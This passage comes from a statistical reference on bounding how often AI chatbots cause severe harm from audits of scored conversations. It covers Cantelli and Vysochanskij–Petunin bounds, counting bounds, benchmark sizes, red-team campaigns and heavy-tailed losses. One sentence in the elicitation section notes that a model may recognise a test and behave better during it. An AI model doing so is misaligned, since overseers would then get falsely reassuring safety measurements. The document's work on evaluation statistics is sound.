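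In the example audit of 1,000 conversations, a score of 0.9 was eight standard deviations above the mean. The probability that the next conversation scores at least that high is at most 16/1,001, or 1.6%. The limit is 1.5% when the mean and variance are known, so at this distance estimating them from the audit raises it only slightly.

### Why the limit stops at 1/(n+1)

Using sample moments makes the bound much looser far from the mean. Once λ² exceeds n − 1, the term n/(1+λ²) rounds down to 0 and the bound stays at 1/(n+1), however much further away the severe level lies. For 1,000 conversations, this happens at about 32 standard deviations. For a loss 1,000 standard deviations above the mean, Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of about one in a million with the true moments, but the bound with sample moments is still 1 in 1,001.

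No proof can give a limit below 1/(n+1) that holds for all distributions. Suppose the logarithm of money losses is spread evenly over an enormous range, so that the largest of n + 1 losses is usually far larger than the rest. The next loss after the audit is the largest with probability 1/(n+1). When it is, and the range is wide enough, it usually lies more than any chosen number of the audit's standard deviations above the audit's mean. The chance of a loss that far above the mean therefore comes as close to 1/(n+1) as we like if we widen the range enough.

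In practice an auditor fixes the severe level s and then computes λ = (s − m)/σ̂. Suppose c of the n audited scores are at least s. Cantelli's inequality, applied to the empirical distribution of the audited scores, shows that c is at most n/(1+λ²). The one-sided limit is therefore at least (c+1)/(n+1).

The auditor can get (c+1)/(n+1) from the count c of severe scores among the n audited outputs, without computing any moments. If p is the true tail probability, the average of (c+1)/(n+1) over all possible audits is (np+1)/(n+1), which is at least p. So for the next output, the sample mean and variance can never improve on a count of the severe scores. This seems to me the most damaging fact about the approach, since the appeal of a moment bound was that it would fall as the severe level rose.

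### An extension of the VP inequality

Priore and Oishi derived their own one-sided Cantelli inequality for sample moments, with σ̂ computed using divisor n:

P(Xₙ₊₁ ≥ m + λσ̂) ≤ (√(n+1) + λ)²/(λ²n + (√(n+1) + λ)²).

They also start from the enlarged list of n + 1 values, but then replace the square root of a sum with a sum of square roots. The resulting formula is smooth, which suits their optimisation methods, but its limit is higher. This limit also tends to 1/(n+1).

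Priore and Oishi (2023) also extend the one-sided VP inequality in *Stochastic Optimal Control For Gaussian Disturbances with Unknown Mean and Variance*. They prove that four ninths of their Cantelli limit is valid when λ is greater than √(5(n+1))/(√(3n) − √5), provided that a certain ratio has a single peak. For 1,000 conversations, λ must exceed about 1.35, which is close to the 1.29 required when the mean and variance are known. The table compares the limits for an audit of that size.

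| Distance above the mean, in standard deviations | Cantelli, true moments | Cantelli, sample moments (exact count) | Cantelli, sample moments (Priore and Oishi) | VP, true moments | VP, sample moments (Priore and Oishi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0.68% | 1.1% |
| 32 | 0.098% | 0.10% | 0.39% | 0.043% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 0.010% | 0.10% | 0.17% | 0.0044% | 0.077% |
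| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.00004% | 0.047% |

The bound in the last column requires the ratio (Xᵢ − m)/σ̂ to have a single peak, where Xᵢ is one of the scores used to compute m and σ̂. A single peak in the harm scores themselves is not enough. For example, losses with an evenly spread logarithm have one peak, at the smallest loss, because their density only falls. But in a list where one loss dwarfs the rest, the ratio is large for that loss and slightly below zero for all the others, which makes two peaks. The chance that the next loss is the dominant one is close to 1/(n+1), which is 9/4 of the value that the VP extension approaches at large distances, so the extension would be wrong for these losses.

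Priore and Oishi show that the condition holds for normally distributed data with at least four samples. That covers their application, a pair of docking satellites, but it is not much use to an auditor, because an auditor who knew that harm scores were normally distributed could get a far lower limit from Student's t-distribution. I found no published proof that extends VP to sample moments for every single-peaked score, and the example of the losses rules out using the four-ninths formula for all of them.

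### The next output and the system's true rate

A next-output inequality is easy to misread because its probability covers both which conversations land in the audit and which conversation comes next, so it averages over lucky and unlucky audits. But a regulator usually wants a statement about the chatbot's true tail probability that holds with 95% confidence.

Suppose the true rate of a yes/no harm is 0.2%. About 13.5% of audits of 1,000 conversations find no harm, and they give a next-output limit of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, which is half the true rate. The next-output inequality still holds, because audits that do find harm give higher limits and the average over all audits is above 0.2%. But a developer who runs one audit and then deploys the chatbot in a million conversations relies on the same limit for all of them. If that audit happened to find no harm, averaging over other possible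 audits doesn't correct the limit.

Markov's inequality can turn the next-output inequality into a limit that holds with 95% confidence. For a fixed λ, let Q be the true share of conversations that score above m + λσ̂. Q varies from audit to audit because m and σ̂ do, and the next-output inequality bounds its average by some number b. By Markov's inequality, Q reaches 20b in at most 5% of audits, so an auditor who wants 95% confidence has to multiply the limit by 20. This raises the lowest limit for 1,000 conversations from 0.1% to 2.0%, and the limit at eight standard deviations from 1.6% to 32%.

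Priore and Oishi call their guarantees "almost surely" valid and contrast them with methods that need a separate confidence level. This claim is too strong because the probability in their theorem is taken over both the sample and the new draw, so a controller designed from an unlucky sample can break its safety requirement. Suppose 99.8% of scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.001, and the other 0.2% between 0.9 and 1. In the 13.5% of audits that contain no high score, their formula gives about 0.10% for the share scoring 0.9 or more, which is half the true figure.

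Their experiments could not have exposed this. In a simulated satellite docking with 2,073 sampled disturbances, the design had to succeed at least 95% of the time, and it succeeded in all 10,000 fresh trials. It scored about four times as high on a measure of fuel use as a rival method that also passed every trial. The disturbances came from the gravity of the Sun and Moon and the Earth's uneven shape, which do not produce the kind of rare catastrophe an auditor is looking for.

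### Confidence limits for scores between 0 and 1

A direct way to get a confidence statement is to compute upper confidence limits for the true mean and standard deviation and put them into Cantelli's formula. For a severe level above the mean, Cantelli's bound increases with both quantities, so the result holds whenever both confidence limits hold.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, provide suitable limits for independent scores between 0 and 1. Let V be the sample variance with divisor n − 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

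μ ≤ m + √(2V·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n−1)),

and, also with probability at least 1 − δ,

σ ≤ √V + √(2·ln(1/δ)/(n−1)).

Note that the mean limit has ln(2/δ) and the standard deviation limit ln(1/δ). Mixing them up is an easy mistake.

The limit on the standard deviation comes first. Replacing one score can lower nV by at most 1. Maurer and Pontil combine this with a bound on the sum of the squared reductions to show that the sample variance V seldom falls far below the true variance σ². The chance that σ² exceeds V by more than t is at most exp(−(n−1)t²/(2σ²)). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for σ gives the limit.

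For the mean, they start from Bennett's inequality, which requires the true variance:

μ ≤ m + √(2σ²·ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

They then replace σ with its upper limit. Either that limit or Bennett's bound can fail, so each is allowed a failure probability of δ/2, which produces the 2 in ln(2/δ), as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains. The constant 7/3 is the sum of 2 from the correction to σ and 1/3 from Bennett's last term. The textbook gives the same constants and adds that Gao and Zhou (2013) improved n − 1 to n in the last term for samples of at least five, which hardly matters here.

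Now take an audit of 1,000 conversations that all score 0, and look for a 95% confidence limit on the share that score 1.

1. Split the 5% error equally, so that δ = 0.025 for each limit.
2. Since m = 0 and V = 0, the mean limit is 7·ln(80)/(3·999) = 30.67/2,997 = 0.0102.
3. The limit on the standard deviation is √(2·ln(40)/999) = √(7.378/999) = 0.0859.
4. The chance that at least one of these limits fails is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%.
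5. Cantelli's formula gives 0.0859²/(0.0859² + (1 − 0.0102)²) = 0.00739/0.98702, or 0.75%.

This corrects the plug-in bound, which was 0 for the same data. But the auditor can get a bound of 0.30% at the same confidence just by counting harms.

Splitting the error probability differently will not close the gap. The proof of the mean limit already contains the limit on the standard deviation, so an auditor can use the mean limit with δ = 0.05 and have both limits hold with a total error probability of at most 0.05. This lowers the answer only from 0.748% to 0.746%. Nearly all of the remaining 0.746% comes from the limit on the standard deviation, which stays well above 0 even though all the scores in the sample are equal.

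Bounding only the mean gives a slightly looser result. With the full 5% error allocated to the mean, Maurer and Pontil's upper limit on it is 0.0086, so by Markov's inequality at most 0.86% score 1. Hoeffding's inequality, an older limit on the mean that ignores the sample variance, would give 3.9%.

Cantelli's limit gets worse quickly at lower severe levels. For the same 1,000 zeros, it is 3.0% for scores of 0.5 or more and 48% for scores of 0.1 or more. Counting gives 0.30% at all these levels.

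In the example audit, with a sample mean and standard deviation of 0.10, the mean limit is 0.120 and the published limit on the standard deviation is 0.186. Cantelli's limit for scores of 0.9 or more rises from the plug-in value of 1.5% to 5.4%. Some of this increase is avoidable. At the end of their proof, Maurer and Pontil use the inequality √(a+b) ≤ √a + √b to get a tidy formula. If we stop one line earlier, the limit is

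σ ≤ √(V + g²) + g, where g = √(ln(1/δ)/(2(n−1))).

This gives 0.152 instead of 0.186, so Cantelli's limit is 3.6%. With 10,000 conversations and the same sample moments, the limit would be 2.0%. The two formulas agree for the sample of zeros.

The same confidence limits also work with the VP inequality, where the only shape condition is that the harm scores themselves have a single peak. This lowers the example audit's limit from 3.6% to 1.6%. If an auditor has good grounds for assuming a single peak, this method is sounder than the extension by Priore and Oishi, and it gives a confidence statement instead of an average over audits.

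Maurer and Pontil's limits require a known maximum score. If no loss can exceed $1 million, the auditor can divide every loss by a million and proceed as before. In the earlier example of the rare million-dollar loss, a typical audit of 1,000 conversations would give an upper limit of about $86,000 on the standard deviation. The true value is about $3,160, so the limit is valid but very loose.

Without a maximum, no sample can provide a finite limit of this kind. If the rare loss in the example were a trillion dollars instead of a million, the true standard deviation would be a million times larger, but 99% of audits of 1,000 conversations would still not contain the loss and would look the same as before. A 95% confidence limit would therefore have to be high enough for the trillion-dollar case and for any larger loss.

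## What a clean sample can show at most

Counting severe scores requires no mean, no variance and no assumption about the shape of the distribution, yet for 1,000 zeros it gave a lower limit than the estimated moments did. Among methods that assume almost nothing about the scores, counting is also close to the best that anyone can do. Lower limits require knowledge from outside the sample. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

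### The counting bound

Let p be the true tail probability at the severe level s. If an auditor draws n conversations independently, the chance that none of them reaches s is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean audit becomes. The counting bound is the rate at which a clean audit would have a probability of only δ:

(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

Doctors use the same formula for small trials in which no patient has the adverse event, as in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. For 1,000 clean scores and 95% confidence, it gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000), or 0.30%.

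The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so at 95% confidence the bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand called this the rule of three in 1983. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/n.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use the rule of three when reporting keyhole operations without disasters. None of the published series he examined included a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

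Some software reports 3.7/n instead, because it computes a two-sided interval and allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* follows this convention even when no harm appears. For 1,000 clean scores, the limit is 0.37%. An auditor who wants only an upper limit can allow the full 5% chance of error at that end.

### When some scores are severe

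Clopper and Pearson extended the idea to any count in 1934. If c of the n scores reach the severe level, their upper limit is the rate p at which finding c or fewer would have probability δ:

Σ C(n, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ, summed over k = 0, …, c.

When c = 0, only the first term remains, which gives the counting bound above. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, write the limits as quantiles of the beta distribution, so the auditor need not solve the equation by hand. The one-sided upper limit is the 1 − δ quantile of the beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c. In an audit of 1,000, one severe score raises the limit from 0.30% to 0.47%, two raise it to 0.63%, and five raise it to 1.05%.

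*Proof that the limit holds.* For a fixed c, the probability of finding c or fewer severe scores falls as the rate rises. The computed limit is therefore below the true rate p only if, at rate p, the probability of c or fewer severe scores is below δ. This is true of the largest such c, and every other such count is smaller, so the limit falls below p with probability less than δ.

The auditor has to choose the sample size n before sampling begins. Someone who keeps sampling until the limit looks acceptable gets many chances at a lucky run, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

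The limit is often slightly higher than necessary because counts are whole numbers. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, calls such one-sided limits exact, meaning that their lowest coverage over all true rates equals the stated confidence. McGrath and Burke find that Clopper–Pearson needs a sample about 40% larger than three approximate intervals do for the same relative precision.

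The Wald interval, the best-known approximation, fails after a clean audit. The 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. When the sample contains no harms, the rate and the standard error are both 0, so the upper limit is also 0, as with the plug-in bound. For a true rate of 1 in 1,000 and a sample of about 600, McGrath and Burke put the interval's coverage at 45%, which is the chance that the sample contains any harm.

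Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines a real count from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Out of 328 prompts, 4 drew a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, and the one-sided upper limit is about 2.8%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts, so nobody outside the company can work out the rate per response, which is what users experience. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by frontier developers and found only one endpoint with an exact numerator and denominator for a yes/no harm.

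### The mixture argument

If a method must be valid for every distribution with a finite variance, it cannot regularly report a bound much below 0.30% after a clean audit, even if it uses all 1,000 scores instead of just counting the severe ones.

Let F, with mean μ and variance σ², be the score distribution of a chatbot that never reaches the severe level. A second chatbot, G, behaves the same way except that it causes an extreme harm with score M ≥ s in a random share ε of conversations.

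1. The tail probability of G is ε.
2. Its variance is (1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)(M − μ)², which is finite, so Cantelli's inequality covers G as well as F.
3. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, an audit of G contains none of the extreme harms. Its scores then follow exactly the same distribution as an audit of F.
4. Let U be the upper limit that the method reports. Validity at confidence 1 − δ means that when the auditor samples G, U falls below ε with probability at most δ. One way for this to happen is that the audit misses every extreme harm and the method then reports less than ε. So (1 − ε)ⁿ·P_F(U < ε) ≤ δ, where P_F is the probability when the auditor samples the harmless chatbot F.

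Dividing gives

P_F(U < ε) ≤ δ/(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 1,000 conversations and 95% confidence, a valid method can report an upper bound below 0.05% in at most 8% of audits of the harmless chatbot, below 0.1% in at most 14%, and below 0.2% in at most 37%. The restriction disappears at 0.30%, where the right side reaches 1.

The auditor gains nothing useful from these small percentages. Nobody would want a method that ignored the data and reported 0 in a random 5% of audits and 100% in the rest, yet it would also be valid at 95% confidence.

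A method that involves no randomness always reports the same number for a sample of 1,000 zeros, so that number has to be at least 0.30%. The 0.75% from estimated moments for the same sample is valid, but no refinement could bring it below the counting bound of 0.30%.

Bahadur and Savage (1956) made a related argument with a stronger conclusion. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* showed that without restrictions on the distribution, no useful confidence interval for a mean exists. (This is Leonard Savage, not the author of the 1961 survey of Chebyshev-type inequalities.) *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a short proof for scores with no upper or lower limit. For any number y above the true mean, mixing in a tiny share of sufficiently extreme scores can move the mean to y, and the share can be so small that a sample of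 n will almost certainly miss it. A valid 95% interval must therefore contain y at least 95% of the time even when the extreme scores are absent. Since this holds for every y, the expected length of the interval is infinite.

The variance has the same problem, as the earlier example of a trillion-dollar loss showed. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) lists it among the quantities that Bahadur and Savage called uncontrollable, meaning that no upper limit computed from the data is guaranteed even a 1% chance of exceeding the true variance whatever the distribution.

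A tail probability is easier to bound because reducing the added share ε reduces the tail probability too, and a clean sample of n conversations limits that share to about 3/n. An auditor can therefore limit how often severe losses occur without being able to limit the average loss per conversation. A clean audit of 1,000 conversations is compatible with a million-dollar loss in one conversation out of 334, for an average loss of about $3,000 per conversation. If the loss could be a billion dollars, the average could be about $3 million.

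Statisticians who want a confidence interval for the mean get around Bahadur and Savage's impossibility result by using knowledge from outside the sample. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) assumes a known range for the values, and *Can we have it all?* (2025) restricts their moments.

A known range does not help with the tail probability in the same way, because the extreme harm can score 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and every step of the mixture argument still works. The auditor needs other information that rules out the second chatbot.

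### A single peak is not enough when scores have no maximum

The Vysochanskij–Petunin (VP) inequality assumes that the distribution has a single peak, and a cluster of extreme harms at M would create a second one. The mixture is easy to modify so that it satisfies this assumption.

If F is unimodal with its mode at m, we can spread the added share ε evenly from m to m + L instead of placing it all at one extreme score. The added density is constant on this interval and 0 elsewhere, so, like the density of F, it never rises to the right of m. The mixture is therefore still unimodal with its mode at m. If F has a point mass at m, the mixture has a slightly smaller one there.

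The fraction of the added share at or above the severe level is 1 − (s − m)/L. This approaches 1 as L grows, so the tail probability approaches ε. The audit still misses the whole added share with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the variance is still finite. For unbounded scores, then, a method that assumes a single peak faces the same restriction as one that does not.

In 99.9% of a hypothetical chatbot's conversations, the loss is a few dollars at most, and larger losses are steadily rarer. In the other 0.1%, losses are spread evenly between zero and $1 million. The severe level is $10,000. The overall distribution has one peak and its true tail probability is 0.099%, but 37% of audits of 1,000 conversations would include no conversations from that 0.1%. An auditor with one of those samples and a standard deviation of $3 would compute a VP limit of about 4 in 100 million, which is too low by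 a factor of roughly 25,000.

The theorem still holds. The true standard deviation is about $18,000, so the severe level is only about half a standard deviation above the mean. With the true moments, the VP limit is about 72%, which is correct but too high to be useful.

### What a known variance buys

Suppose the auditor knows the true mean and variance. The clean sample makes an added share above 3/n implausible, while Cantelli's inequality makes a share above 1/(1 + k²) impossible at k standard deviations above the mean. Knowing the variance therefore helps only when 1/(1 + k²) is below 3/n, which requires k to exceed about √(n/3). With the one-sided VP bound, k needs to exceed only about √(4n/27), which is a third lower.

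| Size of the clean audit | Counting bound at 95% | Cantelli is lower beyond | VP is lower beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.7 standard deviations | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 18 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 58 | 39 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 183 | 122 |

The distances grow with the audit's sample size because the counting bound keeps falling while a bound from known moments does not change. Knowing the variance therefore helps most when the auditor has few samples. The auditor can compute both limits and report the lower one without losing any confidence, since a bound from true moments has no chance of error.

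These distances are hard to reach on a scale from 0 to 1. With a mean of 0.10 and a severe level of 0.9, the true standard deviation would have to be below 0.044 for Cantelli's inequality to give a tighter bound than a clean audit of 1,000, or below 0.066 for VP to do so. The standard deviation in the example audit is 0.10.

For money losses, the gain can be large. In the earlier example, one conversation in 100,000 costs a million dollars, and the true standard deviation is about $3,160. An auditor who knew that figure would get a Cantelli limit of 1 in 100,000 for a million-dollar loss, which matches the true rate, while 1,000 clean conversations give a limit of 1 in 334.

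Nearly all of that variance comes from the rare loss, so an auditor who knew the variance would already know about the rare loss. If the auditor took the figure from an earlier log of a million scored conversations, counting the severe losses in that log would be simpler and would come with a guarantee. An auditor could more believably know a hard limit set by the system's design. For example, if a customer-service agent cannot issue a refund above $500, the auditor knows the largest possible refund without sampling.

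### What a falling density buys on a bounded scale

When scores have a maximum, the added harm cannot spread out indefinitely, so an assumption about the shape of the distribution can tighten the bound. In the example audit no conversation scored above 0.5, and counting limits the probability of such a score to 0.30% at 95% confidence. If the density falls from 0.5 to the maximum of 1, the top fifth of that range, from 0.9 to 1, holds at most a fifth of this probability. At the same confidence, at most about 0.06% of conversations then score 0.9 or more.

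For a general severe level s and a lower level t above which no score fell, the limit is

P(X ≥ s) ≤ ((1 − s)/(1 − t))·(1 − δ^(1/n)).

*Proof.* If the density falls from t to 1, its average height between s and 1 is no greater than its average height between t and 1. The result follows by multiplying each average by the length of its interval and applying the counting bound at t.

Although an auditor should normally choose t before seeing the data, the highest score in the sample is a safe choice here if the density falls from that score onward. The chance that more than a share p of all conversations score above it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the same confidence statement holds.

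This limit falls as the severe level rises, as the moment bounds were meant to, and reaches 0.006% for scores of 0.99 or more. It requires neither the mean nor the variance. At 0.9 it is less than a tenth of the VP limit of 0.7%, even though the VP limit was calculated from the true moments. An auditor with good grounds for assuming a falling density can use that knowledge much better by combining it with a count than by applying the VP inequality.

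The assumption is strong, though, and a clean audit cannot test it because the sample has no scores in the range it covers. Some measured harm scores cluster near 1, which the assumption rules out. If 0.2% of conversations score between 0.9 and 1 and none score between 0.5 and 0.9, about 13.5% of audits of 1,000 conversations would be clean, and each would give a limit of 0.06%. Even if the assumption is false, fewer than one audit in twenty would be clean if the true rate were more than five times the reported limit.

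### How far a clean result should move belief

A regulator may be less interested in the highest plausible rate than in choosing between two candidates. Did a safety update halve the rate of some harm, as the developer says, or leave it where it was? Kaur measures the evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. For n clean prompts, a higher rate p and a lower rate rp, the ratio is

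((1 − p)/(1 − rp))ⁿ.

How strongly a clean sample favors the lower of two possible harm rates depends on the ratio of its probability under the higher rate to its probability under the lower one. A ratio of 1 is no evidence, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 44% after a clean sample.

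The same 520 prompts are more informative about more common harms. Kaur calculates that 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, and that 458 cut those odds to a tenth. Kaur therefore argues that it is an overcorrection to view safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. This seems right for harms that occur once in a hundred prompts, but the argument does not extend to harms that occur once in a million.

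Solving the formula for p gives the boundary. If a clean result has to cut the odds by a factor of 1/τ and the tester can run at most N prompts, the higher rate must be at least about −ln τ/(N(1 − r)). For example, if the odds must be halved, the tester can run 100,000 prompts, and the lower rate is half the higher one, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. If the higher rate is below that, a clean benchmark of that size is too weak to halve the odds. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm lies below the boundary, since the rates are largely unmeasured.

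The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur's example is a regulator who starts from even odds and considers deploying an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator needs a ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Finding a harm can, counterintuitively, be evidence for the lower of two candidate rates. In the paper's example of 520 prompts and candidate rates of 1% and 0.5%, a single harm favors the 0.5% rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five. For rarer harms, a single harm favors the higher rate instead, and once that rate is below about 1.3 in 1,000, finding one harm is stronger evidence than a clean sample.

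### Eight benchmark suites

Kaur applies these calculations to eight evaluation suites, ranging from 250 prompts in XSTest to 2,100 in a subset of SafetyBench. If the true harm rate is 1%, 299 independent prompts are enough to keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are that large. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 prompts are needed, and no suite has that many. At that rate, AdvBench would give a clean result 59% of the time, and StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts, would do so 73% of the time.

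The counting bound puts the harm rate below 0.57% after a clean run of AdvBench and below 0.14% after a clean run of the SafetyBench subset. Each limit applies to prompts similar to that suite's prompts.

Kaur ran no models for this comparison, which uses only the size of each suite and assumed harm rates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The comparison shows what a test of a given size could establish about a harm, not which suite is better.

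Prompts in a suite may also differ from requests in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still be close to what real attackers type. Without some link between benchmark prompts and requests in use, a clean benchmark result puts no limit on the harm rate in use.

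### Independence, scoring and better elicitation

All of these figures assume approximately independent trials. That assumption fails when benchmark prompts are paraphrases of one another, as they often are, or when one user has several conversations. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. In the earlier case of 1,000 conversations, 25 from each of forty users, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample to about 294, and the rule of three gives roughly 1% instead of 0.30%. If each user's conversations all turned out alike, the effective sample would be 40 and the limit 7.2%. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends modeling the dependence to calculate the published limit.

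The figures also assume a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge, who also flags borderline answers, finds a higher harm rate, which can lift a category above the boundary. But this helps only with the broader category. To draw conclusions about catastrophic answers from borderline ones, the auditor needs an assumption about how the two are related, such as the falling density above.

According to Kaur, crossing the boundary efficiently takes a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to reach the same ratio if the unsafe model caused harm on 1 in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. If the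 team would succeed 90% of the time against both models, a failed campaign would not help distinguish them. Attack success rates, which developers often report, are not enough on their own to tell these cases apart.

These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. The tester must measure the first on a model known to have the dangerous capability and the second on a model known to be acceptable. If a model recognises the test and behaves better during it, the first percentage will be too optimistic. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, even with a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to the previous ones.

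The mixture argument concerns conversations drawn at random from use, so it does not conflict with any of this. In a campaign, skilled attackers look for the extreme harm directly, so the chance of missing it can be far below (1 − ε)ⁿ. The campaign tests whether such attackers can produce the harm. To estimate from this how often the harm occurs in ordinary conversations, the auditor would also have to know how often users behave like skilled attackers.

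## Calculations with heavy-tailed harms

Cantelli's inequality and the Vysochanskij–Petunin (VP) inequality both require a finite variance. Harm scores between 0 and 1 always have one. Scores without a maximum, such as money lost, people affected or damage per incident, may not. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

### When the variance is finite

A harm score has a power-law tail with exponent α if the probability of exceeding x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α) once x is large. Doubling x then divides this probability by about 2^α. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) uses wealth as an example. If 1 person in 250 has more than $2 million and 1 in 1,000 has more than $4 million, then 1 in 4,000 has more than $8 million, which corresponds to α = 2. The tail index ξ is 1/α, so a heavier tail has a smaller α and a larger ξ.

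Grouping the losses by doubling (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on) shows when the variance is finite. A group that starts at x has probability roughly x^(−α), and its squared losses are roughly x², so it adds about x^(2−α) to the average squared loss. If α is above 2, each group adds a constant fraction of what the previous one added, and the total is finite. If α is exactly 2, every group adds the same amount, and the total is infinite. The same argument with x in place of x² shows that the mean is finite only if α is above 1, and with x⁴ it shows that the fourth moment is finite only if α is above 4.

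| Exponent α | Tail index ξ | Mean | Variance | Fourth moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | Below 1/4 | Finite | Finite | Finite |
| Above 2, up to 4 | 1/4 to below 1/2 | Finite | Finite | Infinite |
| Above 1, up to 2 | 1/2 to below 1 | Finite | Infinite | Infinite |
| 1 or less | 1 or more | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

### A power law that satisfies both theorems

The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution. With a minimum loss of 1, the probability of a loss of x or more is exactly x^(−α) for every x ≥ 1. The density is highest at 1 and falls from there, so the distribution has a single peak.

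For α = 2.5, the mean is α/(α − 1) = 1.67 and the variance is α/((α − 1)²(α − 2)) = 2.22, so the standard deviation is 1.49. A loss 20 standard deviations above the mean is 31.5, and its true tail probability is 31.5^(−2.5), or 0.018%. The one-sided VP bound is 0.11% and Cantelli's is 0.25%.

| Standard deviations above the mean | True probability | One-sided VP | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1% | 4.4% | 10% |
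| 8 | 0.15% | 0.68% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.018% | 0.11% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 0.00036% | 0.0044% | 0.010% |

Both bounds hold at every distance from the mean, as they must when the moments are known. They get looser further out because they fall as k^(−2) while the true probability falls as k^(−2.5). At 20 standard deviations they overstate the probability by a factor of 6 to 14, whereas an auditor who assumed a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would put it below 1 in 10⁸⁸.

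### Why the sample variance settles slowly

The accuracy of a sample variance depends on the fourth moment, which is infinite in this example. The sample variance still approaches the true value as the audit grows, but its typical error shrinks only as n^(−1/5), compared with n^(−1/2) for scores with a finite fourth moment. To halve the error, the auditor needs 32 times as many conversations instead of 4 times.

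The sample variance is also more often too low than too high. In half of all audits of 1,000 conversations, no loss exceeds 18.4, and the sample variance in those audits averages 1.12, about half the true value of 2.22. It averages 3.32 in the other half, so the average over all audits is correct. For α between 2 and 4, the share of audits that underestimate the variance approaches 2/α as the sample grows, by the standard limit theorem for sums of heavy-tailed quantities. This limit is 80% when α is 2.5 and 95% when α is 2.1.

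So the plug-in bound is usually lower than the bound from the true moments. In this example, the inequalities are loose enough to make up for the error in the variance. An auditor with a sample variance of 1.12 would compute a Cantelli bound of 0.13% and a VP bound of 0.06% on the probability of a loss of 31.5 or more, and both are still above the true 0.018%.

A Pareto distribution follows its power law from the smallest loss upward, so even the moderate losses in a sample give evidence about the large ones. Relying on this would be a mistake. If only one conversation in 10,000 followed the power law and the rest caused no loss, a typical audit of 1,000 conversations would contain no such evidence, and the mixture argument would apply.

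*Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) gives a way to measure this difference. It uses the term "variance gap" for cases where small and moderate values supply little of the variance and very rare ones supply most of it. For n conversations and confidence 1 − δ, its measure is the largest γ such that values within √(nγ/ln(1/δ)) standard deviations of the mean supply at least a fraction γ of the variance. The effective sample size is then nγ. With 1,000 conversations and 95% confidence, γ is about 0.54 for the Pareto distribution with α = 2.5. It is about 0.00001 for the earlier chatbot that costs a user a million dollars once in 100,000 conversations, if the other conversations cost nothing.

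The auditor cannot learn γ from the sample. Hammouda and colleagues prove that the user must state a minimum for γ to get an upper limit on the variance, but not to get a lower limit.

It is still worth making a rough check of how much of the sum of fourth powers in an audit comes from the single largest observation. Taleb found that this share was 79% for 56 years of the S&P 500 and 94% for 46 years of silver prices, compared with about 0.8% for normally distributed data. A share that high in an audit would show that the sample variance is unstable. The variance may still be unstable when the share is low, since the audit may have missed the largest harms.

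### When the variance is infinite

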